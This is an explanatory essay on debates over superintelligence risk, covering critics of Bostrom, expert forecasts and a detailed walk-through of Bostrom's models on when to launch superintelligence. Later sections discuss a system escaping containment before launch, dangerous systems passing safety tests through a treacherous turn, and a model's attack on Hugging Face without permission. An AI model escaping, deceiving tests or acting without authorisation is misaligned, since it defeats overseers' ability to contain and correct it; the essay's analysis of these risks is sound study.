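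Brundage did not think the book had settled whether an intelligence explosion was likely. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall of complexity, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning about existential risk from AI.

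Brundage also criticised the book for containing few practical proposals. For example, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which technologies these were or how to do it.

### Those who think Bostrom understated the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares do not share Bostrom's optimism about giving a machine the right values. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop its development.

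In the comments on Carlsmith, Soares says he expects so little warning because he thinks the quality of thought matters far more than the quantity. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If AI quickly improves from the child's level of thinking to the engineer's, it might suddenly be able to design microscopic machines that spread through the human population and kill everyone at once. An AI that had worked out 90 per cent of the design would have far less than 90 per cent of the power.

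Carlsmith doubts that technology usually works like this. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and designers needed years to reach the roughly 1,600 miles required to cross the Atlantic. He accepts that the comparison with six-year-olds is more persuasive, because AI could improve a great deal from one generation of models to the next.

A reader who commented on the exchange objected more broadly to Soares's confidence, because nobody yet knows how to build the systems in question and the concepts people use to describe them are confused. The reader thought the claims about how such systems would behave could well be true, but could not see how anyone could be more than 95 per cent sure of them. This objection applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI will be safe.

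### Those who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and businesses then have to reorganise their work around it, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to keep control of what AI systems are allowed to do. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead of preparing for a superintelligence.

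This view fits how people adopt most technology, and it gives a reason to doubt that fast progress in a laboratory would quickly transform the world. It is less reassuring about an AI that acts without permission, since the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that no business had adopted. But Hugging Face detected the attack, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

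### The political critique

Other critics focus less on whether Bostrom's premises are true than on who benefits from talk about them. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, argues that the fear of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. He says that by warning of a catastrophe, their leaders present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them attract investment and avoid democratic control. He includes Anthropic, whose emphasis on safety he calls "elaborate safety theatre".

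O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this talk draws attention away from people AI already harms. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs and poorly paid workers who look at violent and abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it out. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks.

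O'Sullivan credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, but says that Bostrom's book also "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse" without containing any technical AI research. He does not deny that the idea of superintelligence is worth studying, but objects that people in business and politics treat the arrival of superintelligent machines as inevitable and stop asking whether anyone should build them.

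A company's financial interest is a good reason to distrust its warnings, but it does not make any of Bostrom's premises false. His conclusion is also inconvenient for the companies, because they would have to know how to make a superintelligence safe before building one. Many people who fear superintelligence would support two of O'Sullivan's own proposals, which are to make developers demonstrate safety before they release a system and to set international limits on the most dangerous research.

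Swoboda and colleagues examined an earlier version of the claim that existential risk is a distraction and found little evidence for it. They think ChatGPT's success explains the boom in AI investment more simply than talk of extinction does. They also observe that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products. In 2024 the governor of California signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if existential risk were a distraction.

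The two sides interpret President Biden's executive order on AI differently. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as proof that governments still deal with bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan accepts that the order mentions such problems, but says its toughest requirements applied only to the largest models and to future systems. These descriptions can both be correct, so the order does not settle whether concern about future AI has crowded out concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two concerns can compete for resources, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

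### What experts expect

The median dates of 2040 and 2050 that Bostrom gave in the talk come from a survey he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption held science back. Only 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific, though Bostrom concluded only that human-level AI within the lifetime of people then alive was not a ridiculous idea.

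*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. But when respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the combined forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording heavily influenced the forecasts.

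Some respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent. Other respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which means these figures are not precise measurements of a settled opinion. The survey predates most of the progress that has made AI agents useful.

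In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger knows much more than most outsiders about how companies train and test their models. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so estimates from people in the field may be higher than those of equally well-informed people elsewhere. Carlsmith admits to a similar bias, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

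The estimates also measure different things. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, Carlsmith's covers any permanent loss of human control by 2070, and the survey's main question had no time limit, so averaging them would be meaningless. No one can check them against past cases either, as weather forecasters can by counting how often it rained on days they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain.

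The figures show that many experts in the field take the possibility of disaster seriously, so it is not a fringe belief. They are much less useful for choosing a policy. A risk of either 5 or 77 per cent would justify a great deal of safety research, but the case for delaying superintelligence also depends on what people would lose by waiting, which Bostrom tried to calculate in 2026.

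## Bostrom's later view on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's earlier work mostly concerns the dangers of building a superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what people could lose by waiting to build one. He concludes that people alive today would often do best to accept a high risk of catastrophe, and that very long delays would seldom serve their interests.

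### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which other writers had used. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live only a few more months. The operation could kill them at once, but it could also give them many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon might make sense, but the patient could die first.

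Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right values could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, meaning here that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's best-known work on existential risk had instead emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another guide from the reading group for his 2014 book, Bostrom had already noted in the book that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

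### The 97 per cent result

Bostrom measures outcomes in expected years of life. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 to estimate that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

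In the simplest model, people must launch a superintelligence now or never. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97 per cent. At 97 per cent, people can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have already. At 98 per cent they can expect only 28.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also allows for quality of life, so a year twice as good counts as two. If the 60 years were twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

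When Bostrom posted the paper online, one reader pointed out that the model does not distinguish a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone from the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people, and would therefore justify killing nearly everybody so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". It ignores how the benefits are shared and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same.

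### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people delay the launch of superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk, just as a patient with a 97 per cent chance of dying in surgery would ask whether the odds might be better next year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting for the first year cuts it by 5 percentage points, and the average person has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in that time, so the wait is worthwhile. But each year's improvement is smaller than the last. After about nine years the risk is down to 19 per cent, and another year would reduce it by only about 2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths. Bostrom's general formula is:

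best wait in years = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which it falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year. The present death rate, m₀, is 1/40, and the death rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

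| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because people gain little by waiting for slow research and don't need to wait long for fast research. A higher initial risk also justifies a longer wait. Somebody who put the initial risk at 99 per cent, and expected it to fall by 5 per cent a year, should want to wait about 22 years.

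Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. He discounts the future, so that a year of life counts for 3 per cent less with each year of delay. This makes the distant centuries less valuable and favours waiting. He also supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours speed. Finally, he gives extra years a diminishing value, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. The following table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year:

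| Version of the model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With better lives as well | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With diminishing value as well | 8.4 years | 21% |

The changes move the launch by only a few years, and every version accepts at least a 15 per cent risk that everybody dies.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Repeating the calculation in the first row for somebody with 10 years left to live gives a best wait of about four months, compared with nearly 13 years for somebody with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as some approaches to public policy do, would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them cannot wait long.

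Bostrom rejects the objection that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life and would gain little from more years. He thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

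### Fast development and a late pause

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Until developers can build a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use its abilities in the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

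This makes a short pause at the end especially valuable. Suppose the finished system has a 20 per cent risk, a year of study reduces this to 8 per cent, and a second year reduces it only to 7.2 per cent. About 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of delay. The first year is clearly worthwhile because it lowers the risk by 12 points, but the second is not, because it lowers the risk by less than 1 point.

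Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build the system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. In some versions of the model, the best policy even speeds up the early stage so that the productive period of study begins sooner.

He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. If hardware and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so that people never received the benefits.

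Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. However, he says any current lead is only a few months. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.

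### How the pause fits with his doubts about closed systems

Bostrom's policy requires people to contain a dangerous system safely while they study it. Although he said that the genie would get out "sooner or later", he has long accepted closed systems as a temporary measure, and a one-year pause is consistent with that. He would also like the pause to come before developers scale the system up to its full power, because a less powerful system should be easier to contain.

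The models nevertheless leave out an important danger, which is that the system might escape before people launch it. They allow for a higher death rate during the pause, for example because weaker AI has helped somebody to make a biological weapon, but they assume that the system itself can cause a catastrophe only after launch. In the example above, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it escapes at the start of the year, when the risk is still 20 per cent. The total risk is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 per cent, which is still much better than launching immediately. But a system with dangerous goals would be more likely to escape than a harmless one. If every dangerous system escaped at the start of the pause, the risk would remain at 20 per cent.

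Even then, pausing would be little worse than launching the same system straight away. The possibility of escape is a stronger objection to the other half of the policy, fast development, which brings forward the day when a dangerous system first exists. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a system can do harm even if its developer decides not to deploy it.

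Bostrom's treatment of safety tests raises a similar problem. In one model, people consider seven levels of risk for the finished system equally likely. These range from 1 to 99 per cent and average 50 per cent. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 per cent. But if every dangerous system were planning a treacherous turn, all of them would pass. The estimate would then stay at 50 per cent, and the late pause would be much less useful.

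The paper also shifts emphasis from Bostrom's 2015 talk, in which he wanted people to solve as much of the control problem as possible in advance. He now expects the most productive safety work to begin once the machine exists.

### Criticism of the paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls it an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, and considers that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He acknowledges that Bostrom openly restricts the analysis to existing people, but describes this as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and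 leaving future generations for later.

Several readers in the online discussion also argued that the result depends on the restriction, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping it out each year. Waiting then does far less harm, because the deaths of individuals no longer count. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is below 1 per cent instead of 19. Binder (2021) similarly found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom cites, that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

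Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse after considering everything. He thinks it might deserve some weight alongside other views, like one party in a parliament, so it is worth knowing what it recommends. When a reader objected that people do care about humanity's future, he answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. He had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already long, and said he might never return to them. His defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but anyone who uses the paper to decide policy also needs an analysis of future generations' interests.

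Other readers thought the models left out better ways to save lives, such as anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses cryonics. Another reader feared that a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people in control of one, could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models do not cover this possibility, because the worst outcome they include is death.

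Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the chance to live to 1,000.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. One could reply that a delay also affects people without their consent, since someone with a terminal illness might prefer the gamble. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks only for a majority. Bostrom's own figures put the best launch dates for people with different life expectancies more than a decade apart, which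 makes such a vote seem more necessary.

### Bostrom's current position

Bostrom had already expressed enthusiasm for advanced AI before the paper. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying it could unlock "much greater space for human flourishing". He also listed four problems that people need to solve: giving AI the right values, preventing people from misusing it, treating digital minds well if they have moral status, and making sure our superintelligence gets along with any others that exist in the universe.

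*AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, is advertised as explaining why Bostrom thinks people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation". But as Häggström notes, the timing paper does not retreat from Bostrom's earlier view that a premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Its models take the risk as an input and give results for anything from 1 to 99 per cent. They add the downsides of waiting to his earlier argument but give no reason to think that a superintelligence would be any safer.
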